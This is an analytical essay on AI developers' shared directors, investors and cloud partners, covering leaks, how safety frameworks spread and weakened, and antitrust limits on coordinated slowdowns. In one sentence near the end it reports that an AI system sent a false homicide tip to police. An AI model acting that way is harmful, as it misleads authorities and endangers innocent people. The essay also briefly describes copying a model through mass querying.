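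Less is public about what Amazon and Google can learn from Anthropic. But nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, and the companies that run them can probably see those sales as they happen. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly results, so its total revenue is less of a secret, but daily figures for each model would still be useful to a competitor.

Amazon may be able to see even more now that OpenAI is free to sell through Amazon's cloud and Amazon invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both developers sell through Amazon's marketplace, Amazon can tell when a customer switches from one to the other. Neither developer could easily get that information about its rival.

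### OpenAI's rules for investors

In messages from October 2022 that Heath reproduces, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Brockman planned to offer Collison shares on the condition that he didn't invest in other developers of large models.

xAI accused OpenAI of organizing a boycott in 2024. Altman denied it and described a milder rule, under which investors lost access to confidential information if they made more than passive investments in a competitor.

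The 2022 messages became public only after the judge had found xAI's evidence too weak for an injunction. They show that OpenAI's leaders had considered the kind of condition that Altman later denied imposing, but not that Collison accepted it or that OpenAI asked anyone for the same promise in 2024.

Both approaches protect OpenAI's secrets, but a promise not to fund competitors also makes it harder for those competitors to raise money. Withdrawing information leaves investors free to put money where they like, and it would be enough if leaks were OpenAI's only concern.

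The milder rule still leaves some gaps. A firm with a small stake in a rival and no board seat may count as a passive investor, so it could keep receiving confidential figures from both companies. An investor that does lose access also remembers what it has already learned. If it saw OpenAI's plans for the year in January and joined a rival's board in February, most of those plans would still be useful.

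### Firewalls and recusal

A venture capital firm with partners on two developers' boards can set up a firewall between those partners. Each would keep their board papers in files that the other couldn't open, and neither would discuss the companies at partners' meetings. Restricting access to documents is fairly easy, and computer records can show who opened them.

The firm still has to decide how much more to invest in each developer. The people who decide will want to know how both are doing, and they may well also advise the two partners. The firm could let each partner decide alone, but would then lose much of the benefit of having colleagues. No study has measured how well firewalls work at investors in AI.

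Firewalls are even harder to maintain when a cloud company's engineers work inside a developer. An engineer who returns after a year can bring back no files and still remember which experiments failed. The cloud company could keep that engineer away from its own models for some time, but a strict firewall would defeat the purpose if the company sent the engineer to learn.

A company can also ask directors to stay out of decisions in which they have a conflict of interest, which is called recusal. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports that Altman owned large stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI. He told a court that he had recused himself from key discussions with them. A House committee has asked him about OpenAI's policies on such conflicts.

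Recusal relies on the company knowing about the conflict. In an earlier deposition, Altman couldn't list all the companies he had invested in that did business with OpenAI, and said a conflicts committee kept track of them. Helen Toner, another of the directors who dismissed him, testified that the board had learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund only after fellow director Adam D'Angelo heard people asking about the fund at a dinner.

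A director who leaves the room before a vote may already have read the proposal, so to prevent leaks a company also has to keep the papers from that director. OpenAI's board therefore tried to decide which outside roles were acceptable at all. Toner said the directors agreed to exclude anyone closely involved with a company that was training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. A director could still run a company that only used such models.

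People can also use conflict rules for other purposes, as may have happened with D'Angelo on OpenAI's board. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose product Poe offers models from several developers. In April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict, although Quora didn't train its own large models. Toner came to believe that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove a director who had begun to supervise them more closely. This is only her account, and she later voted to dismiss Altman. Still, a vague conflict rule would make it easier for a chief executive to remove an inconvenient director.

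### Has an AI capability leaked this way?

Reid Hoffman is the closest known case of a director linking two developers of large models. He was still on OpenAI's board in 2022 when he co-founded Inflection AI, which planned to compete with OpenAI. That October, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that he felt betrayed. Hoffman had presumably seen the demonstration of GPT-4 that summer, and he also sat on Microsoft's board, so he could have passed on a great deal. But Altman wrote in the same exchange that Hoffman was generally a good board member, and neither he nor Sutskever accused Hoffman of sharing secrets. Section 8 probably didn't apply to Hoffman's link with Inflection, because the company had little or nothing to sell until after he left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

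There is more explicit evidence about information moving between rivals in the case of Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and advised OpenAI. In 2018, after Musk had left OpenAI's board, she texted him to ask whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing". He told her to stay close and friendly, and said he planned to recruit several of its employees to Tesla, according to Gold, in *How a mother of Elon Musk’s children became a key witness*.

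That exchange took place before Zilis joined OpenAI's board, on which she served from 2020 to 2023, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI alleged that while she was a director, she knew before the public did that Musk planned to start a competitor. If so, she kept his plan secret from the rest of OpenAI's board.

Zilis denied passing board information to Musk, according to Particle.news' *Shivon Zilis Confirms Musk’s 2020 Sperm Offer*. She also voted for Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which Musk strongly criticized, so she wasn't simply following his wishes. None of the messages reported from the trial describe her giving him a training method or model test results.

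Leaks by other routes are better documented. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing more than 500 files about the company's AI chips and computing systems, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding had secretly started a company in China while he still worked at Google, so he had a post at two companies. But he got the files through his job as an engineer, and a Google director would have had no reason to download them.

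A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without an insider, by asking the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models this way. The copying company doesn't get the model's weights or training methods, but it may not need them if it can reproduce enough of the model's behavior.

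Training methods probably leak mainly through hiring. An experienced researcher knows which experiments worked and why, and can use that knowledge at a new employer without taking any files. California makes this easier by refusing to enforce non-compete clauses. Companies pay a great deal for such people. The FTC staff cite a report that Google spent $2.7 billion on a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who then became one of the three leaders of its Gemini models. In another deal, in March 2024, Inflection's chief executive became head of Microsoft's AI division.

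Shared directors and financial investors are more likely to leak business information that a researcher might not know, such as when a rival will run out of money or which product it has decided to abandon. These leaks would also be much harder to detect, because a director can reveal a release date in conversation without leaving the kind of records created by downloading weights or sending millions of questions to a model.

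## Do shared directors spread safety practices?

Shared directors probably carry practices from one company to another, but the effect is usually small, and bad practices spread this way as well as good ones. There is little sign that shared directors have done much for AI safety. Most leading AI developers published a safety framework between 2023 and 2025, and those with links to an earlier adopter mostly published no sooner than those without.

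### How boards copy each other

Much of the research is about defenses against takeovers. One of these, the poison pill, lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a hostile bidder's stake gets too large, which makes the takeover far more expensive. In 1991 the sociologist Gerald Davis found that large American companies were more likely to adopt a poison pill if they shared directors with companies that already had one.

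That finding may be out of date. Chu and Davis (2016) report that ties to earlier adopters "can no longer explain diffusion of practices" across the network of American boards. The network used to have an inner circle of people who each sat on many boards, but companies no longer recruit directors in a way that would sustain one. A shared director might still influence the two companies involved, but a new practice is less likely to spread across the economy this way.

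Even the older results are hard to interpret, because companies choose directors who already think as they do. *Corporate Governance Propagation through Overlapping Directors* (Bouwman, 2011) calls this the familiarity effect. The match is never perfect, because companies also have other reasons for choosing a director. Directors can therefore still pull a company toward practices they know from elsewhere, which the paper calls the influence effect.

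The familiarity effect can produce a correlation by itself. Suppose half of all AI developers are cautious, and 60 percent of the cautious ones publish a safety framework, compared with 20 percent of the others. Suppose also that each group shares directors only within itself, and that the directors have no influence. Then 50 percent of developers linked to one with a framework will have a framework too, compared with 33 percent of those linked to one without. Someone who saw just these two figures might conclude that shared directors spread frameworks.

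To separate influence from selection, researchers look for a change that affects only one company in a linked pair. *Peer Effects in Corporate Governance Practices* (Marcus 2021) describes a study by Marcus and three coauthors of state laws that make it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Managers at the affected companies added more protections for themselves. The researchers then looked at companies incorporated in other states that had shared a director with an affected company before its law passed. They scored each company by counting up to six provisions that protect managers. For each point that the laws added to the affected companies' score, the unaffected companies' score rose by a third of a point.

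The details suggest that boards learned from the directors they shared. The effect was larger when the shared director sat on the committee responsible for governance, and when that director's other company had changed the most. It was smaller where the rest of the board had more experience, especially with takeovers. If AI developers are similar, a shared director would have the most influence on a safety committee whose other members knew little about safety. The study's design doesn't rule out every other explanation, because companies that share a director may also share lawyers, who could have spread the practices instead.

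In *Shared Directors, Shared Decisions*, Shi (2025) studied what happens when two companies stop sharing a director. Many boards make their members retire at 70, 72 or 75, and when a director reaches that age is unrelated to whether either company is about to raise its dividend. Shi compared pairs of companies before and after their shared director reached 72. Sharing a director raised by about 1 percentage point the chance that one company would copy the other's large dividend increase, and the effect on copying stock splits was similar. The effects were smaller for starting to pay dividends and issuing new shares, and Shi found no clear effect for four other kinds of decision.

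Long-serving outside directors with few other commitments had the most influence. A company's own performance had little effect on how much it copied, and its shares tended to do badly when it copied something investors had disliked at the earlier company. So boards don't seem to be very selective about what they copy.

Shi opens with Bill Campbell, who helped negotiate the no-poach agreement between Apple and Google. Campbell was also on the board of Intuit, which paid its first cash dividend in late 2011. A few quarters later, Apple resumed its dividend after 17 years without one. But Apple also had nearly $100 billion in cash and shareholders who wanted some of it, so a single case like this is weak evidence that shared directors spread practices between companies.

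Shared directors may influence a board's decisions as well as pass on information. After a Delaware court let a company retroactively withdraw a former director's legal protection, some other companies changed their rules to prevent this. Barzuza and Curtis (2017), in *Board Interlocks and Outside Directors’ Protection*, found that companies were more likely to make this change if one of their outside directors also served at a company that had made it. An earlier version, *Interlocking Board Seats and Protection for Directors after Schoon*, calls this surprising because the ruling was public. Barzuza and Curtis suggest that a director who has seen another board agree to something can bargain harder for it. This matters for AI because safety frameworks are also public, and a shared director might still persuade a board to adopt a policy that its members had read and ignored.

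### Bad practices spread too

A stock option lets an executive buy shares at the price on the day the company grants it. If the price today is $20 and the company pretends it granted the option on a day when the price was $14, the executive immediately gains $6 a share. Many American companies secretly backdated options. *Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) found that a company was more likely to start backdating if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that already did it. The increase was about a third of the average rate, so if 3 percent of companies would normally have started, about 4 percent of companies with such a link would have.

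Companies hid backdating, so others couldn't have copied it from public documents. This is therefore better evidence of a private channel than most studies of openly announced policies provide. But directors weren't the only channel, since companies were also more likely to begin backdating if they had the same auditor as a company that backdated, or were in the same area. *How Do Accounting Practices Spread* reports that a company's odds of beginning were 53 to 88 percent higher if its law firm had another client that backdated, even after accounting for shared directors.

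AI developers also have unpublished practices that might spread through shared directors. A director could tell one developer's board how another's checks its safety team's conclusions before a release. The same director could also mention that the other developer had cut its testing from six weeks to two and nobody had noticed.

### Pollution and cybersecurity

Studies of pollution are closer to AI safety, since pollution also harms people outside the company. In *Director appointments, boardroom networks, and firm environmental performance*, Chen, De Silva and Slechten matched American directors to 18,941 industrial sites between 2000 and 2017. They scored each director by the share of sites they oversaw, across all their companies, that had released toxic chemicals the year before. A board's score is the average of its members' scores.

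When a board's score was worse by one standard deviation, or 35 percentage points, its sites released 81 percent more toxic chemicals. Much of this was selection. Companies preferred to appoint directors with clean records, and a director's score includes the company's own sites, so part of the 81 percent is probably circular. Chen and colleagues tried to remove these effects in two ways:

- They replaced each real board with the one that a statistical model predicted from the wider network of directors. The increase fell to 25 percent.
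- They looked only at companies where the board, its members' other positions and the company's own pollution had all stayed the same for two years. The board's score could then change only because a director's other company became cleaner or dirtier. The increase was 33 percent.

The second comparison is more convincing because a company can't have chosen its directors in response to something that happened later at another company. The two companies might still have responded to the same new technology or public campaign, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have strictly proved cause and effect. But an effect of a quarter to a third is large, and people outside the company can measure pollution better than they can measure most aspects of AI safety.

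When a company's chief information officer, the executive who runs its computer systems, joins another company's board, that other company seems to become less likely to suffer a data breach, but the officer's own company seems to become more likely to suffer one. *Asymmetric Learning Effects of Chief Information Officer Outside Board Appointments* found this pattern in 17,227 yearly records of chief information officers from 2005 to 2022. The appointing companies benefited even when the officer's own company had already suffered a breach, perhaps because the officer had learned from it.

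The likely reason is that these officers spend their time on the other board teaching and bring little knowledge back. Companies with a separate head of information security among their top managers were less vulnerable. An AI developer whose head of safety joined another developer's board might similarly weaken its own safety work, unless it had a strong deputy.

Copying can also be superficial. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025) is based on 38 interviews with directors, security officers and consultants. The directors took their ideas about overseeing security from regulators, industry groups and similar companies. Boards whose members lacked expertise could follow all accepted procedures and still provide little real oversight. Counting how many developers have a safety framework could therefore exaggerate how much safer they have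 become.

A bigger problem in applying any of this to leading AI developers is that they compete with each other. Shi's study covers only companies that don't compete directly, and most legal links are between such companies. A company loses nothing if an unrelated one copies its dividend policy or its waste treatment. But an AI developer may have spent months working out how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a director who could share that method with a competitor could also leak the test results, which may reveal what the model can do.

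### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first of the major safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards as its models' abilities became more dangerous, and committed the company to pause if the safeguards fell behind those abilities. OpenAI said the next month that it was writing a similar policy, and published it that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and most of the others in February 2025.

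| Developer | First framework | Link to an earlier adopter | Other likely influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | None, because it was first | Advice from an outside testing group |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | No shared director | Anthropic's example, British summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Google owned shares in Anthropic | Seoul summit the following week |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Shares in OpenAI, and an observer on its board until July 2024 | Deadline agreed in Seoul |
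| Amazon | February 2025 | Shares in Anthropic | Deadline agreed in Seoul |
| Meta | February 2025 | No shared director | Deadline agreed in Seoul |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Some of the same investors as OpenAI | Deadline agreed in Seoul |

Microsoft is the best test of whether a boardroom link helped. Its observer, Deannah Templeton, was attending OpenAI's board meetings when OpenAI published its safety framework. If that link had spread the practice, Microsoft should have adopted its own framework earlier than companies without one. Microsoft published its framework fourteen months after OpenAI, in the same month as Meta, which had no one in OpenAI's boardroom. Reid Hoffman can't have brought a framework from OpenAI to Microsoft, because he left OpenAI's board before either company had one.

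Investors don't seem to have made much difference either. Amazon announced its investment in Anthropic within a week of Anthropic publishing its framework, but didn't publish its own until February 2025. Only Google fits the theory reasonably well. It had invested in Anthropic by February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported the amount as $300 million, and it published its framework nine months before Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. But DeepMind had been working on AI safety for years before the investment. In May 2023 its researchers published a paper on testing models for extreme risks with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and nonprofits. Researchers at the first three developers to publish a framework were therefore already discussing the main idea openly, and didn't need a shared director to pass it on.

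Governments are a much better explanation for the timing. The British government asked developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit, and Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI published theirs during the Paris summit or in the few weeks before it. The French developer Mistral made the same promise but missed the deadline.

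Public imitation probably explains more of the content of safety policies than shared directors do. Anthropic wanted its rivals to copy it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a company spokesperson said Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which developers would compete to be careful. Its policy was public, so rivals could copy it without an inside source. Developers could also discuss safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

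Moves between employers are harder to assess. According to Nolan, Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough. They took what they had learned at OpenAI with them, but this can't explain why OpenAI later adopted a framework like theirs. Some people have since moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, including a researcher hired in February 2026 to run the team responsible for OpenAI's framework. Someone in that job could change a developer's daily practice far more than a director who attends a few meetings a year.

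Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. All the developers in the table already had one by then, so the law can't explain why they first wrote them. It mainly makes it harder for them to abandon the practice. It also makes future frameworks poor evidence of shared directors' influence, since two developers that obey the same law will have similar frameworks whether or not they share a director.

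Shared directors could still privately influence practices that the frameworks leave out, such as how long testers get with a model or who can overrule them. Those details would be the best place to look for a director's influence, but developers rarely publish them.

### How the promises weakened

Developers have also weakened their frameworks in similar ways. In October 2024, Anthropic added a note that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same dangerous abilities without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision made some of its measures depend on whether other developers took similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

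Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone would do little good if less careful developers continued. In November 2026, hundreds of people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers cited the dropped commitment as one of their reasons (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

This sequence can be explained without a shared director. Each change was public, and each developer justified its change by citing what its competitors might do. Competition gave developers a reason to be less careful, although it was supposed to make them more careful. A shared director could in theory have slowed the decline by assuring each board that the other developer was still being careful. But a director who learned that one developer was about to relax its safeguards could just as easily have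 led the other to relax its own sooner.

Anthropic's board also had to approve the policy change, after consulting the trust that elects most of the directors. Anthropic's arrangements to protect its mission therefore didn't prevent the change, though the directors and trustees may have sincerely agreed with it.

When a board's policies change, the kind of directors it recruits can change too. Marcus and his coauthors found that after the laws made life easier for managers, companies in those states became more likely to recruit directors from other companies that favored managers. If developers come to see strict safety promises as a handicap, they may likewise choose directors who agree, and those directors could take the same view to other boards.

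### Investors who wanted to make AI safer

Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from the video-calling service Skype, is the clearest example of someone who bought stakes in AI developers to make them safer. He invested early in DeepMind and sat on its board before Google bought it in 2014. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who appears to be Tallinn put his fund's stake at about 1 percent. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021) lists Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google head Eric Schmidt among the other investors.

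Tallinn had left DeepMind's board years before Anthropic existed, and he chose not to join Anthropic's, so he was not a director of two rivals at the same time. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone who would represent his concerns well. Muehlhauser became a director and was on the board when Anthropic published its framework. This is about the closest the record comes to an investor placing a safety-minded director just before a developer adopted an important safety policy. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI over safety and would probably have written such a policy anyway.

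In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. By the spring of 2023 he thought the strategy had failed. Anthropic and other developers he had funded had refused to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and he complained that they worried in private but avoided public steps that would help. He still considered Anthropic much more careful than its rivals, and said it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, for safety reasons. But he had feared from the start that funding another developer would speed up the race.

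His attempt to displace other investors' money was unlikely to work for long. Anthropic's entire 2021 round was about a six-hundredth of the more than $80 billion the company raised when it went public. Once a developer has shown it can make money, it no longer needs investors who care about safety, and any influence they still have depends on whether its leaders want to listen.

A gift for a specific safety program may have a more definite result than an investment in shares, which leaves the company free to spend the money on anything. In 2020, Tallinn gave 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether to Faculty AI, a London company he had already invested in, for safety work on problems such as biased algorithms and data privacy (Fortune, 2020).

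Moskovitz had closer ties to two leading developers. He donated to OpenAI early on, fell out with its leaders as it became more commercial, then invested in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as an observer. On the day Anthropic went public, he told the New York Times that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that every leading developer should slow down. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces much of the article. The couple had moved their shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally. That makes their stated motive more believable, but it doesn't show that they changed anything at Anthropic.

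Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Tuna funded, also connected the two developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, after Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2023 he helped develop the idea of safety frameworks with an outside testing group, now called METR, which also advised Anthropic on its policy. The group was then part of a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who was also an Anthropic trustee. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

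These people probably helped safety frameworks spread, but mostly by writing about them publicly and openly advising several developers. Karnofsky had left OpenAI's board two years before OpenAI adopted a framework. A small group of people who knew each other well had pursued the same idea at nonprofits, at Anthropic and at summits, and most of them could have done so without a seat on any board.

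Christiano's recent move to the OpenAI Foundation's board may eventually provide a better test. OpenAI already had a framework, so a sign of influence would be its adoption of practices that Anthropic used but never published. Even that would be hard to attribute to what Christiano learned at Anthropic, because he worked on testing models for the US government between the two roles.

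## Could AI developers lawfully coordinate on safety through these ties?

AI developers can probably share safety research and agree on common tests without breaking US antitrust law. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, even if the participants are sincere, and making one privately through a shared director or investor would be the worst way to do it. In September 2026, the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a slowdown, and customers sued within a week.

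### Output limits and safety standards

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which means weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are per se illegal, whatever the reason for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, puts agreements to limit output in the same group. If two developers promise each other not to release a new model before June, they have agreed to limit output, at least in form.

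Developers can share a safety standard without agreeing on how much to produce or when. If they all use the same tests to check whether a model helps with biological weapons, each can still release a model as soon as it passes. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and would probably uphold the standard if any developer could use the tests and they were no stricter than the risk required.

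Safety standards can still hide a restraint on competition, for example if only the largest developers can afford the tests. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires. The company and its allies had packed a safety standards group's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

A coordinated slowdown might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to compete for jobs on price, arguing that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. An industry therefore can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is too dangerous.

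Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. This seems optimistic, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer. Developers would do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition. A shared test can help competition by showing customers which models are safer, but it is hard to see how a joint delay would.

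### One slowdown, arranged in four ways

Suppose two developers are each considering pausing for three months of safety work before training a more capable model. Each thinks the work is worth $200 million. Pausing together would cost each of them $100 million in sales, but a developer that paused alone would lose $400 million as customers left, and the other would gain $300 million.

Each developer would be $100 million better off if both paused, but $200 million worse off if it paused alone. Each would do even better by promising to pause and then continuing, so neither can rely on the other's promise alone. They need a way to check on each other and some penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that a court would treat both as evidence of an illegal agreement.

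| How the slowdown happens | Probable treatment under Section 1 | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer pauses alone | Lawful, because there is no agreement | Anyone who reads the announcement, and outside evaluators if the developer lets them in |
| They agree publicly through a standards body | Common tests are probably lawful; a common stopping date is probably per se illegal | Members, the press, enforcement agencies and courts |
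| A government asks them to | Lawful if a statute requires it or each complies separately; a request doesn't protect an agreement between them | Congress and the courts, if the request is public |
| A shared investor or director arranges it privately | Probably per se illegal, and a shared director may violate Section 8 too | Probably nobody, until an investigation or lawsuit turns up the messages |

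**Pausing alone.** On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral. One developer can achieve little this way. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

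Anthropic had earlier described a pause less carefully. According to Felstead, in an essay about AI systems that build their successors, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. That sounds more like an offer, and a competitor that publicly replied "then so will we" might complete an agreement. Even an unaccepted offer can be a problem, because the FTC has treated invitations to collude as unfair competition. An announcement is therefore safest when it doesn't depend on what rivals do.

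**A public agreement.** Felstead describes a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with an auditor who runs the tests and calls the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between developers, though one developer's failed test would still keep another's product off the market. If each developer had to stop only when its own model failed, the scheme would look much more like an ordinary safety standard, but it would do less to slow a race.

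Developers would not be conspiring if they obeyed a statute that required them to stop when their models reached a certain level of ability. A government request would give them much less protection. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, even if officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved.

Officials can reduce the antitrust risk by asking each developer separately. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to, so OpenAI didn't have to agree on anything with a competitor. The article also raises the concern that developers can't safely agree to show the government their models 90 days before release instead of the 30 days in a recent executive order. That is probably true,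 but the government could ask each of them for 90 days. Developers may also lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down, because antitrust law generally doesn't punish companies for petitioning the government.

An investor with shares in both developers could privately ask each in turn whether it would wait if the other did. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the investor as the hub. The investor could be liable too, even though it doesn't build models. In 2015 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple, which wasn't a publisher, had broken Section 1 by organizing an agreement among book publishers to raise e-book prices.

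The legality would depend heavily on what the shared investor or director said to each developer. An investor or director who only advises each developer to be careful has probably done nothing wrong. But if either tells one developer that the other will wait if it waits too, a court could find that there was an agreement. A jury might also doubt that safety was the reason, since an investor with shares in both developers would benefit from weaker competition anyway.

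### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed that each company first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. He then wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

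*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him by that night. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

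On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), seeking an injunction and three times their losses. The plaintiffs argue that the companies' slowdown could harm paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to under the engineers' case.

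The lawsuit has an obvious weakness because calling for the industry to slow down, as several chief executives did, isn't the same as agreeing on how much each company will slow down or when. The plaintiffs would also have to show which better models they would otherwise have had. Their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. If the judge lets the case continue, however, they can demand records of those weeks of work between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which might contain more definite evidence of an agreement.

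### An "AI OPEC"?

Some people feared that the developers would form an "AI OPEC", named after the group of oil-exporting countries that limits production to support prices. A slowdown could be profitable. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on each new model and has to release one every six months to keep up with its rivals. If they all agree to wait nine months instead, it trains four models instead of six over three years, saving $2 billion a year without losing customers to those rivals. Developers that sincerely cared about safety would save as much as cynical ones, so the savings aren't evidence of their motives.

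A slowdown would also benefit whichever developer is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, describes unease about pacing among startups that use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

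In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) replied in Semafor that Mark Zuckerberg wanted no part of such a group and that technology executives compete by habit. The point about Zuckerberg is stronger, because habit didn't stop Google and other technology companies from agreeing in the 2000s not to recruit each other's staff. If Meta stayed out, it could take customers from the developers that slowed down, and so could Chinese developers, who are only months behind. Outsiders would undermine a sincere safety slowdown in the same way, so if an AI cartel is unlikely to hold together, a voluntary pause probably is too.

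### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as the companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

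The Accord gives developers little legal protection for a slowdown, because the government didn't ask for one. The commitments it does contain are probably lawful, since a company that hires an auditor can still release models as quickly as it likes. That freedom may also have attracted Meta and Nvidia, which had not joined the call to slow down. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding, which would reduce the antitrust risk further.

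*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) argues that the leading companies are building a national self-governing structure. It says that President Trump has endorsed a framework in which the companies regulate themselves and potentially each other. Regulating each other is more worrying for competition than self-regulation, because companies that inspect their rivals could learn what those rivals are about to release. The government still has a role, though. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its AI systems had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House insisted that companies must report such incidents.

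### What officials have said

No current federal guidance explains how AI developers may cooperate on safety. In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on whether to issue new ones. Several commenters, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) and a former FTC general counsel now at the Mercatus Center, asked that new guidelines cover AI security.

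Officials have been cautious about cooperation and hostile to a broad exemption. In Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would still act against unlawful collaborations. Three days after Amodei's essay, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the two together would protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said this was his personal opinion, but the administration later seemed to agree, going by Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

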